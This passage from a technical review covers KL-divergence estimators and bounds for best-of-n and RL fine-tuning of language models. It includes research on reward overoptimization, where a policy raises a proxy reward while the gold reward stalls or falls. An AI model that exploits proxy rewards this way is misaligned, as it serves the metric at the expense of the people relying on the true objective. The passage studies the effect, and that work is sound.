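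Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show how to estimate the ratio of a response's best-of-n probability to its reference probability without access to the model's probabilities. The ratio equals n times the response's chance of winning against n − 1 fresh draws, with identical copies sharing the win. They estimate it by counting how many responses in a stored pool score lower and how many are copies. For n = 2 and a pool of M responses, of which L score lower and D are copies, the estimate is 2(L + D/2)/M. For the preferred side of the fair coin, L and D are each about M/2, so the estimate is about 1.5, the correct ratio.

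They use the ratio to estimate the true reward of best-of-n, not its KL. Averaging the ratio's logarithm over winning responses, each scored against a separately drawn pool, would give an estimate of the KL. That estimate would be too low on average, because the logarithm of a noisy unbiased estimate is biased downward. Phan and colleagues use the same reasoning for their lower bound on soft best-of-n. With the formula as the upper bound, an experimenter could bracket the true KL using reward scores alone, provided the pool is much larger than n. Schweisthal and colleagues already have suitable data, with 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. They plot their results against n, and accuracy peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

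### What an experimenter should check

Duplicate responses are the easiest warning sign to check. The theorem of Beirami and colleagues limits the gap to four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch, so if one batch in 50 contains a single identical pair, the gap is at most about 0.08 nats. If duplicates are common, the bound is too loose to help, and it matters more whether the winning response has copies. Tied proxy scores have the same effect as identical texts, so they count too. Ties can come from the number format. For example, a reward model that outputs scores in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only 128 different values available between 1 and 2.

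Answer length matters because it affects the total probability of the response. If the winner's probability is below 1/n, the estimator d_n(ε) differs from the formula by less than 0.03 nats. The correction therefore matters only for winners with a log-probability above −6.9 at n = 1,000, or above −11 at n = 60,000. If a model's tokens average a log-probability of −0.3 each, these are answers shorter than about 23 and 37 tokens, respectively. A few short-answer prompts lower the mean KL only modestly. If one prompt in ten has a ceiling of 0.69 nats and the formula is exact on the others, the mean KL at n = 1,000 is 5.39 instead of 5.91, and its square root is 2.32 instead of 2.43.

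Lowering the temperature makes duplicates more frequent. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, each a choice between a 90% option and a 10% option. At temperature 1, the most likely answer has a probability of 35%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of each 90% option rises to 98.8%, and that of the same answer rises to 88%. If the proxy prefers that answer, the KL can be at most 1.05 nats at temperature 1 and 0.12 nats at temperature 0.5.

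The choice of reference policy also matters with temperature or truncated sampling. The formula bounds the KL from the distribution that produced the samples, so it can be too low if the other points on the plot use the unmodified model as their reference. Nucleus sampling, for instance, discards the least likely tokens at each position and keeps a set with a total probability of at least, say, 90%. That alone can add as much as 0.105 nats per token, or 10.5 nats over a 100-token answer, while selecting the best of 1,000 samples adds at most 5.9. To put such results on a common axis, the experimenter has to take each winner's log-probability under the sampling distribution, subtract its log-probability under the unmodified model, and add the average difference to the KL from the sampling distribution.

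## Studies of sampled KL estimators for trained policies

The best-of-n formula works because the proxy's ranking of responses determines the optimized policy. RL has no such formula because the trained policy depends on every update, and two runs with the same number of steps can end at different distances from the reference policy. Computing the KL exactly by summing over all responses isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. Experimenters therefore sample responses from the trained policy and average a function of each response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies. They choose a function whose mean equals or approximates the KL.

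### k1, k2 and k3

The usual functions come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, who later co-wrote the scaling-law paper of Gao and colleagues. For a response y drawn from π, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is simply the log-ratio, so its average is the KL by definition. Its weakness is that positive and negative values have to cancel before the true size appears. k2 avoids this by squaring, so every sample counts as evidence of distance, but its average is no longer exactly the KL.

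k3 keeps the correct average and is never negative. Schulman builds it with a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that one adds to an estimator to cancel some of its noise. Here the quantity is r − 1. Its mean under π is zero, because averaging π_ref/π over samples from π just adds up the reference probabilities, which total 1. It also tends to be high when −log r is low, so adding the two cancels noise. Any multiple λ gives an unbiased estimator, −log r + λ(r − 1). The λ with the least variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman takes λ = 1. Since log r never exceeds r − 1, that choice guarantees a result of zero or more.

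The three-response example from the first section, where optimization moved probability from A to C, shows all three at work.

| Response | π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3 | −1.099 | 0.603 | 0.901 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average under π | | | 0.585 | 0.768 | 0.585 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true KL of 0.585 nats, and k2 is about 30% too high. The standard deviation of a single sample is 1.09 nats for k1 and 0.38 for k3.

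Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with variance 1, using ten million samples. The true KL is 0.005 nats when the means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 nats when they are 1 apart. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
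| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At 0.005 nats, k1 needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. k2 and k3 are nearly identical at that distance, because when r is close to 1 the leading term of k3 is (log r)²/2, which is k2. At 0.5 nats, k1 needs only 1.4 times as many samples as k3. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2, and k3 became a common default in RL software. But he tested only up to 0.5 nats, and overoptimization experiments often reach 10 or more.

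### The same test at ten nats

The formulas for these Gaussians are exact, so they can be applied beyond the cases in Schulman's post. The figures in the rest of this subsection and the next are calculated this way and do not come from his post. If the true KL is K, the variance of k1 is 2K, the mean of k2 is K + K²/2, and the variance of k3 is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K. These formulas reproduce his table at K = 0.005 and K = 0.5.

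When the true KL is 10 nats, a single k1 sample has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 nats. That is 0.45 times the true KL, compared with 20 times in Schulman's first test, so k1 becomes relatively more precise as the policies separate. Averaging k1 over 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 0.14 nats. k2 averages 60 nats, six times the true value. k3 is still unbiased, but its standard deviation is close to e^10, or about 22,000 nats.

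The average of r is 1 at any KL, but at ten nats almost all of that average comes from responses that the reference produces often and the trained policy hardly ever produces. In a typical sample of 1,000 responses, the average of r is closer to 0.1 than 1, so k3 is about 0.9 nats too low. The error can't be detected from the sample, because the large values of r that would correct it are missing. The least-variance λ for these Gaussians is 2K/(e^(2K) − 1), which is 0.995 at 0.005 nats, 0.58 at 0.5 and 0.00000004 at 10. With λ fixed at 1, the control variate makes k3 noisier than k1 whenever the KL exceeds 0.63 nats.

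The √(2K) rule for k1 extends beyond this toy example. Log-ratios are sums of many token contributions, so they tend to be roughly normally distributed. If they are, r can average 1 only if the variance of k1 is about twice its mean K, which gives a standard deviation of about √(2K).

### Splitting the KL over tokens

RL software usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, which is different from applying it to the whole response. The sum is still an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL, and it can be far less noisy. Suppose the ten nats are spread evenly over a number of independent tokens, each with its own pair of Gaussians:

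| Tokens sharing the 10 nats | Standard deviation of summed k1 | Mean of summed k2 | Standard deviation of summed k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 60 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 35 | 210 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

If a total KL of 10 nats is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each token contributes 0.1 nats, within the range where Schulman's tests favour k3. The standard deviation of k3 is then a third of k1's, and the bias of k2 falls to 5%. With ten tokens, at 1 nat each, k3 is already noisier than k1. How the total is divided among tokens makes no difference to k1.

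The precision of k3 therefore depends on how evenly the KL is spread across tokens, which an experimenter doesn't know in advance. Optimization often changes a few decisions a great deal, such as whether to open with an apology, and leaves most tokens nearly as they were. Suppose that at one position the reference writes "Sorry" 90% of the time, the trained policy writes it 0.1% of the time, and both otherwise write "Sure". The exact KL at that position is 2.29 nats. k3 is 1.40 when the policy writes "Sure" and 892 when it writes "Sorry". A sample of 100 responses will most likely contain no "Sorry" and give an estimate of 1.40, nearly 0.9 nats too low. k1 is 2.30 for "Sure" and −6.80 for "Sorry", so its estimate from the same sample would be only 0.01 nats too high.

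For a policy several nats from its reference, k1 is the safer default, and computing k3 from the same samples takes almost no extra compute. The two estimators have the same mean when the sampling is correct, so a large disagreement suggests that the samples miss rare responses or that one of the sampling mismatches described below is present.

Rounding also becomes a problem when the policy is very close to the reference. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that subtracting two separately rounded log-probabilities can erase a small log-ratio, which affects k1 and k2, and that k3 loses precision because r − 1 and log r are nearly equal. For example, with a token log-ratio of 0.0001, k3 should be 0.000000005, which is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. Amos recommends replacing the subtraction with a series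 expansion. Lower-precision number formats make these errors larger. The errors matter mostly for the first few points of an RL run, and at several nats they are small compared with the sampling noise.

### The Rao–Blackwellized estimator

The noise in k1 has two sources: which token the policy happened to pick at each position, and which text it had written before that. The first is avoidable, because the network computes the probability of every possible next token, not just the one it picks. Amini and colleagues therefore replace each sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average given the preceding text:

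Σ_t Σ_v π(v|y_<t) log [π(v|y_<t) / π_ref(v|y_<t)]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the end token. The inner sum is the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, so no term can be negative. Averaging over responses gives the whole-response KL by the identity in the first section. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average is known in statistics as Rao–Blackwellization, and hence the estimator's name.

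For the 100 independent tokens above, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator returns exactly 10 nats from a single response, because the KL at each position does not depend on the text before it. In the "Sorry" example, it returns 2.29 whichever word the policy writes. With a real model, the KL at later positions depends on the earlier text, so the noise from sampling that text remains.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2 trained to write film reviews. They fine-tuned it on preference pairs to make the reviews positive, and measured its KL from the version before this fine-tuning. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses per prompt. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, aggregated over prompts, of estimates that each use 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt.

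| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k1 with a fitted multiple of r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator roughly halves the variance of k1, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. Fitting λ instead of fixing it at 1 makes k3 about as good as k1 but no better. This agrees with the Gaussian formula, under which the best λ at 6.76 nats would be about 0.00002. If ±0.16 is the spread of a mean over 512 prompts, k1's noise for a single response is 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats, close to the 3.7 nats given by the √(2K) rule.

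k3 fails in both respects. Its standard deviation is 16 times that of k1, and its mean is 0.48 nats too low even though k3 is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r. Missing rare responses would produce the same error. On the same samples, the averages of k3 and k1 differ by exactly the average of r − 1, so r averaged 0.52 instead of 1. The trouble was worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model very occasionally wrote a negative review of a kind the original model had written often. This was k3 applied to whole responses, however, and the result does not show that the token-by-token version would have failed on the same model.

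The paper also claims to prove that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator never has more variance than k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the original paper, report in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that this is false in general. A filtered policy can be a counterexample, because every accepted response has the log-ratio −log w, which makes k1 constant. Suppose the reference writes two tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the filter rejects only 11. The three remaining responses are equally likely, and k1 is log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, for all of them. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.057 nats if the first token is 0 and 0.750 nats if it is 1. Its mean is correct, but its standard deviation is 0.33 nats, compared with zero for k1.

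In this example the log-ratios of the two tokens offset each other. A first token of 1 contributes −0.405, and the 0 that must follow contributes 0.693. Averaging at each position removes the noise there but also the offset. The published proof does not account for this because it assumes that the text sampled at different positions is independent.

In practice the estimator still does well. Re and colleagues tested the same kind of averaging on seven losses and divergences, including KL, and found lower variance than plain sampling in every configuration. They also give a version that restores the guarantee, by starting from k1 and moving only a fraction α of the way to the Rao–Blackwellized estimate. At the best α, the variance cannot exceed that of k1. (In the two-token example the best α is 0.)

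The extra computing time is small, since generating a token already requires scoring the whole vocabulary. Memory is the greater obstacle. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the full distributions take up 400 megabytes per model in 32-bit numbers, while k1 needs only 1,000 numbers per model. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that production systems store only the top probabilities at each position, typically at most 20, plus the total of the rest. Treating the rest as one outcome makes the estimate too low on average, because merging outcomes can only lower a KL. An experimenter measuring a saved policy can avoid both the storage and the bias by running both models over the finished responses and reducing each position to a single number before moving to the next.

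### Error bars over prompts and responses

The figures of ±0.16 and ±0.11 describe repeated sampling on the same 512 prompts. They leave out the variation between prompts, which matters if the reported KL is supposed to hold for prompts of that kind in general. With P prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the mean is

B²/P + W²/(Pm)

where B is the standard deviation of the true KL between prompts and W is the noise of a single response. Suppose B is 5 nats and W is 4.5. One response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.21 nats, but ten responses to each of 100 prompts give 0.52, for the same number of responses. A better estimator lowers only W. Halving W² would reduce the second figure from 0.52 to 0.51, so adding prompts helps far more there than Rao–Blackwellization.

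Using the same prompts for every checkpoint of a run cancels much of the variation between prompts when comparing checkpoints. The right error bar therefore depends on whether the claim is about one policy's KL or the order of several policies by KL. Neither error bar covers variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the run.

### Biases from outside the estimator

An unbiased KL estimator stays unbiased only if the samples come from the policy being measured. RL systems often generate responses in large batches while training continues, so the samples come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Suppose that in the three-response example π_old is halfway between the reference and the current policy, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Averaging the current policy's log-ratios over samples from π_old gives 0.04 nats, while the true KL is 0.585. Averaging k3 over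 the same samples gives 0.60, which is close to the true value only by coincidence.

One correction is to weight each response by π/π_old, which gives k1 the correct mean. Over a long response, this weight is a product of hundreds of token ratios, so it can vary enormously. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that training code usually applies token-level weights or no weights instead.

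The KL in a training log can also differ from the current policy's KL from the reference model. Amini and colleagues examined the estimator that several open-source libraries use with PPO. It weights the samples correctly but uses the old policy's log-ratio, log(π_old/π_ref), instead of the current policy's. Its mean is KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old), so the logged value is too low by KL(π‖π_old), which measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch. PPO keeps this difference small, but for a plot it is simpler to estimate the KL from fresh responses sampled from the saved checkpoint.

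Sampling settings cause a similar mismatch. If responses come from the trained model at temperature 0.7 and the software scores them at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is not the KL of the model at either temperature. Nucleus sampling can make k3 far too low. In the previous section's example, which keeps the top 90% of the probability at each position, every token has r = 0.9. Over 100 tokens, k1 correctly gives 10.5 nats, but k3 gives 0.5. The error arises because r − 1 averages to zero only if the sampling policy can produce everything the reference can, and nucleus sampling violates that condition at every token.

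*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) omits the KL term from the training loss for responses that reach the maximum length. Omitting those responses from a KL measurement would bias it. Suppose a fifth of the responses reach the limit and contribute 20 nats each, while the others average 8. The mean is 10.4 nats, but leaving out the cut-off responses gives 8. Including them, with KL summed up to the cut, gives the exact KL between the two policies under that length limit, which is the right quantity if the gold model scores the same cut-off texts. The paper also softly clips large probability ratios to prevent overflow in k3-style terms. This is reasonable in a loss, but it would make a k3 measurement too low, because the correct mean depends on the rare large ratios.

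Multiplying a logged per-token mean by the average response length gives the whole-response KL only if the software pooled all tokens in the batch before dividing. For example, if one response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10, and another has 900 tokens and a log-ratio of 18, the pooled mean is 0.028 per token. Multiplying by the average length of 500 gives the correct 14 nats. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives 0.06 per token, and multiplying by 500 gives 30 nats.

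### Measuring KL and penalizing it

Many RL runs also estimate the KL during training and use the estimate as a penalty, with coefficient β, to keep the policy near its reference. The penalty changes the policy's parameters through its gradient, and an estimator that gives the right KL value can still give the wrong gradient.

The policy enters the KL twice, in the log-ratio and in the choice of which responses to average over. The gradient therefore has two parts. For an unbiased estimator k,

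∇KL = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇log π]

Developers can put the KL penalty in the loss and differentiate the estimate directly, which yields only the first part of the gradient. Or they can subtract the penalty from the reward as a fixed number, so that training makes responses with a high estimate less likely, which yields only the second part.

Tang and Munos work out what happens when the estimator is put in the loss and differentiated. Differentiating k1 gives ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no KL penalty on average, whatever the value of β. Differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref). This gradient comes entirely from the control variate r − 1, so multiplying r − 1 by a different λ would change the strength of the penalty while leaving the KL estimate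 unbiased. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient is correct on average for a single choice.

For text, a correct token-level gradient is still incomplete because a loss that treats each position separately ignores how each token affects later ones. Tang and Munos account for this effect by multiplying the gradient at each token by the sum of all log-ratios from that token onward.

They then tested how much these errors matter. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a weak KL penalty, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest that this was because the policy stayed close enough to its reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between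 them, which was large at the start. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, k3 in the loss reduced it only a little, and sequence-level gradients reduced it fastest.

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with automatically checked answers, using four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
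|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus a token-level gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

An example makes sense of the collapse with k3 in the reward. If the policy now produces a response a tenth as often as the reference does, k1 is −2.3 for that response, so subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus that draws the policy back. k3 is 6.7, so subtracting it gives a penalty that makes the response rarer still. Shah and colleagues themselves point to the high bias and variance of this configuration.

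Using k1 in the reward gave better models than using k3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. At β = 0.05, its average advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient, also beat k3 in the loss. The ranking held when the samples came from stale policies, although none of the four gradients is exactly right in that case. These experiments have no gold reward that could fall while a proxy rises, so they are evidence about training stability and accuracy, not about overoptimization.

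Reducing the noise in a correct gradient also helps. Amini and colleagues trained 18 GPT-2 models with a Rao–Blackwellized gradient and 18 with the ordinary one, over a range of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellized gradient.

A wrong gradient changes which policy a run reaches, but that policy still has a well-defined KL, which can be estimated from fresh samples. If responses A, B and C from the earlier table have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, the intended penalty leads to a policy with a KL of 0.30 nats and an average reward of 1.06. Penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) instead, as k3 in the loss does here, leads to a KL of 0.49 nats and an average reward of 1.21. Both are valid points on a plot of reward against KL, but the second lies slightly below the best possible curve, since the intended penalty with a smaller β would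 reach a reward of 1.23 at the same KL. Two runs with the same β are therefore comparable only if their penalties take the same form, and a run with k1 in the loss should be grouped with the unpenalized runs.

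## Proofs about how much reward a given KL can buy

KL can limit the reward a policy achieves if extreme rewards are rare enough among the reference policy's responses, even though the definition of KL does not involve reward.

### The square-root law

If the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a given prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average reward for that prompt by more than σ√(2K).

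The proof compares the policy π with the tilted policy π_t, proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)), where r is the reward and t > 0. Since KL is never negative,

0 ≤ KL(π‖π_t) = KL(π‖π_ref) − t·(E_π[r] − μ) + log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))]

For a normal distribution the last term is t²σ²/2. Rearranging and dividing by t gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This inequality holds for every t, and its right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The tilted policy reaches this limit, since tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by tσ² and leaves its spread unchanged, at a KL of t²σ²/2.

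The first nat can therefore raise reward by at most 1.41 standard deviations and ten nats by at most 4.47, with the tenth nat raising the limit by only 0.23. In terms of d = √KL, the limit is √2·σ·d, a straight line through the origin. This is the main theoretical reason for using d, because even perfect optimization appears to slow down when plotted against KL. When reward is plotted against d, a curve that bends away from a straight line is falling behind the best possible policy.

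Best-of-n comes close to the limit when it ranks responses by the same normally distributed reward that is being measured:

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain of best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

The law applies to each prompt separately, which is a reason to take the root of the KL before averaging over prompts. If σ is the same for every prompt, a policy that moves 10 nats on half its prompts and none on the rest can gain at most 2.24σ on average, while one that moves 5 nats on every prompt can gain up to 3.16σ. Both policies have an average KL of 5 nats, so taking the root after averaging would miss this difference.

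Applying the same argument to −r shows that a policy within K nats cannot lose more than σ√(2K) either. If gold rewards are normal under the reference policy, every curve of gold reward against d must therefore stay inside a wedge with slopes of ±√2·σ. Where the curve peaks depends on how the proxy relates to the gold reward. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, tilting toward the proxy gives a gold gain of exactly ρσ√(2K), which never peaks, so a gold reward that rises and then falls requires some departure from that model.

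### Rewards that are not normal

The proof requires only an upper limit on the term log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))], not a normal distribution. Mroueh states the law for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that this term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, where σ may exceed the standard deviation. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, including the fair coin from the earlier section, which has σ = 0.5. Best-of-n can raise the coin's average reward by at most 0.5, at a KL of 0.69 nats. The law's upper limit at that KL is 0.59.

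If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma, which includes exponential tails), the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c describes how heavy they are. The second term dominates at large K, so a plot against d could curve upward even if the measurements are accurate. Mroueh points out that a better optimization algorithm cannot exceed these limits. Exceeding them requires a reference policy with a different distribution of rewards.

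For best-of-n, the usual formula for K still gives a valid limit, though possibly a looser one. A second bound uses the KL in the opposite direction. If the optimized policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_π, the gain is also at most σ_π√(2·KL(π_ref‖π)). This bound is tighter when optimization has made the rewards much less variable without making any of the reference's usual responses very rare. Best-of-n makes the reference's worst responses extremely rare, so the second bound doesn't help there.

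Mroueh also tries to extend the square-root law from proxy to gold reward. For RL with a KL penalty, the upper bound on the gold gain is a square-root term minus δ times a KL, which resembles the rise and fall in the experiments. But the subtracted KL is that of a different policy, one tilted toward the gold reward, and the fall in the bound comes from assuming that the proxy's overestimation is at least δ times that KL. For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that proxy and gold differ by at most ε on every response. The bound on the gold gain is then the usual square root plus at most 2ε, which never falls as n grows.

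### How much gain the preference data can support

A proxy trained on few comparisons contains little information about the gold reward, however many nats a policy spends on it. Aouad and colleagues put this limit and the KL limit into one bound. Their model has a fixed universe of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. The preference data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come, and the reference policy picks among relevant responses without regard to reward. Any policy that uses the comparisons then satisfies

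gold gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The half containing K is the square-root law, with the KL averaged over prompts and datasets. The law applies because the reference policy chooses its response independently of the rewards, so that response's reward is normally distributed.

The half with M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. The most a policy can do is pick the best response that is both relevant and in the data, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be the gain from that best response, or zero if none is better than average. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(r − μ)) over the candidates, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

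E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

which is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimizing over t gives the second half. The proof never uses the way the proxy was trained, and it allows noisy labels.

When p is 1% and M is 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7 nats, so the gain cannot exceed 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats and raise the limit to only 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM).

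They also show that the bound is nearly attainable. They concentrate the comparisons on about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so M = 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and keeps the best. Its KL is at most K, and when both K and the amount of relevant data are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. With noisy labels, they rank responses by the share of comparisons won, and the extra loss vanishes as the dataset grows.

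The theory predicts that gold reward will level off, but gives no reason for it to fall. The proxy in the construction is the expected gold reward given the data, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, and a larger KL budget can never lower the average gold reward achieved by optimizing the proxy. Overoptimization in this model would require a proxy that makes worse use of the data.

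### Testing the data limit

In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding training prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They used proxies of three sizes. For evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter reference model for each of 128 new prompts.

For best-of-n, they computed K with the usual formula, which gives 8.0 nats at the largest n, 8,192. For tilting, they used the exact KL of the reweighted pool of responses. This KL cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, no matter how far the corresponding policy over all possible responses would have moved.

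The function a + b√(log M) was fitted to ten peaks, one for each value of M. Each peak is the highest average gold gain over all the strengths of optimization tried. The fit explained 97 to 99% of the variance with noiseless labels and 95 to 96% with noisy ones, about a third of which differed from the noiseless version. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, replacing √(log M) with √M explained 80% of the variance, and replacing it with M explained 57%.

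These results rule out fast growth with M, but they are weaker evidence that the growth follows √(log M). In that same setting, a fit to log M explained 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for √(log M), and the log M fit was slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two fits are similar because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and is close to a linear function of log M over that range. The √(log M) fit was still statistically significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

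The fits also test only the half of the bound that contains M. They use the height of each peak but not the K at which it occurred, so they do not test the advice to let K grow like log(pM). They would also be the same whether gold reward declined or levelled off after the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes but do not say in their discussion which of these happened.

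The theory does not describe the experiment exactly. The evaluation prompts were not in the training data, so a policy restricted to responses that had appeared in comparisons would have had none to choose from. The proxies improved gold reward because they generalized to new text. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of such generalization, but nobody can read its value directly from a real dataset. On the four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed, with a skew toward low values.

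### Heavy-tailed proxy errors

The square-root law fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. They prove that, under this heavy-tail condition, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

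The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Because each of these responses has a reward above t, the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL is roughly (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

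For example, suppose the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ for t of 1 or more, and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of the extreme responses from one in a billion to 1%, and the average proxy reward rises by 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.0003 nats. The distribution has a standard deviation of 0.87, so someone who carelessly applied the square-root law would calculate a maximum gain of 0.02 at that KL. If c grows slowly with t, the gain is unlimited.

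If the true reward is light-tailed, the law still applies to it, and a policy with almost zero KL from the reference has almost the same true reward. On an overoptimization plot, the proxy would rise steeply next to the vertical axis while the gold reward barely changed. The "catastrophe" is that the true reward fails to improve, not that it falls much.

With light tails, the true reward can instead keep improving. If X and V are independent, tilting by exp(t(X + V)) is the same as tilting X and V separately, so at a given t the true reward V improves as much as it would without the error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that V has no upper bound. Part of the KL still comes from tilting the error, as in the jointly normal case above.

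Replacing KL with another penalty would not entirely remove the problem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, including independence, keeping only the responses above a proxy threshold has the same two outcomes. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the reference level if the error has the heavier tail, and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed enough. Best-of-n is close to such a filter, so heavy-tailed errors could produce a gold curve that rises and then falls back to its starting level, this time at a large KL.

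*Catastrophic Goodhart* found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models it tested. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 sampled chat responses looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found higher-scoring token sequences, but the reference model was very unlikely to write them. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by 0.03. The search could have missed better sequences, and a light-tailed proxy does not strictly guarantee a light-tailed error. Still, heavy tails are not the most likely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

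Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the cause is dependence between error and true reward. In one of their examples, V is standard normal and the proxy has a large normal error when V is between −1 and 1 but no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every V and its tails are light. Yet almost every response with a very high proxy reward has a V in the middle range, so the true reward stays bounded as the threshold rises. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because within that range a higher V makes it easier to pass.)

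### Other measures of distance

Mroueh bounds several other divergences for best-of-n. These are upper bounds, like the KL formula, and are exact under the same conditions. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref over responses from the optimized policy, minus 1.

| Measure | Formula | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
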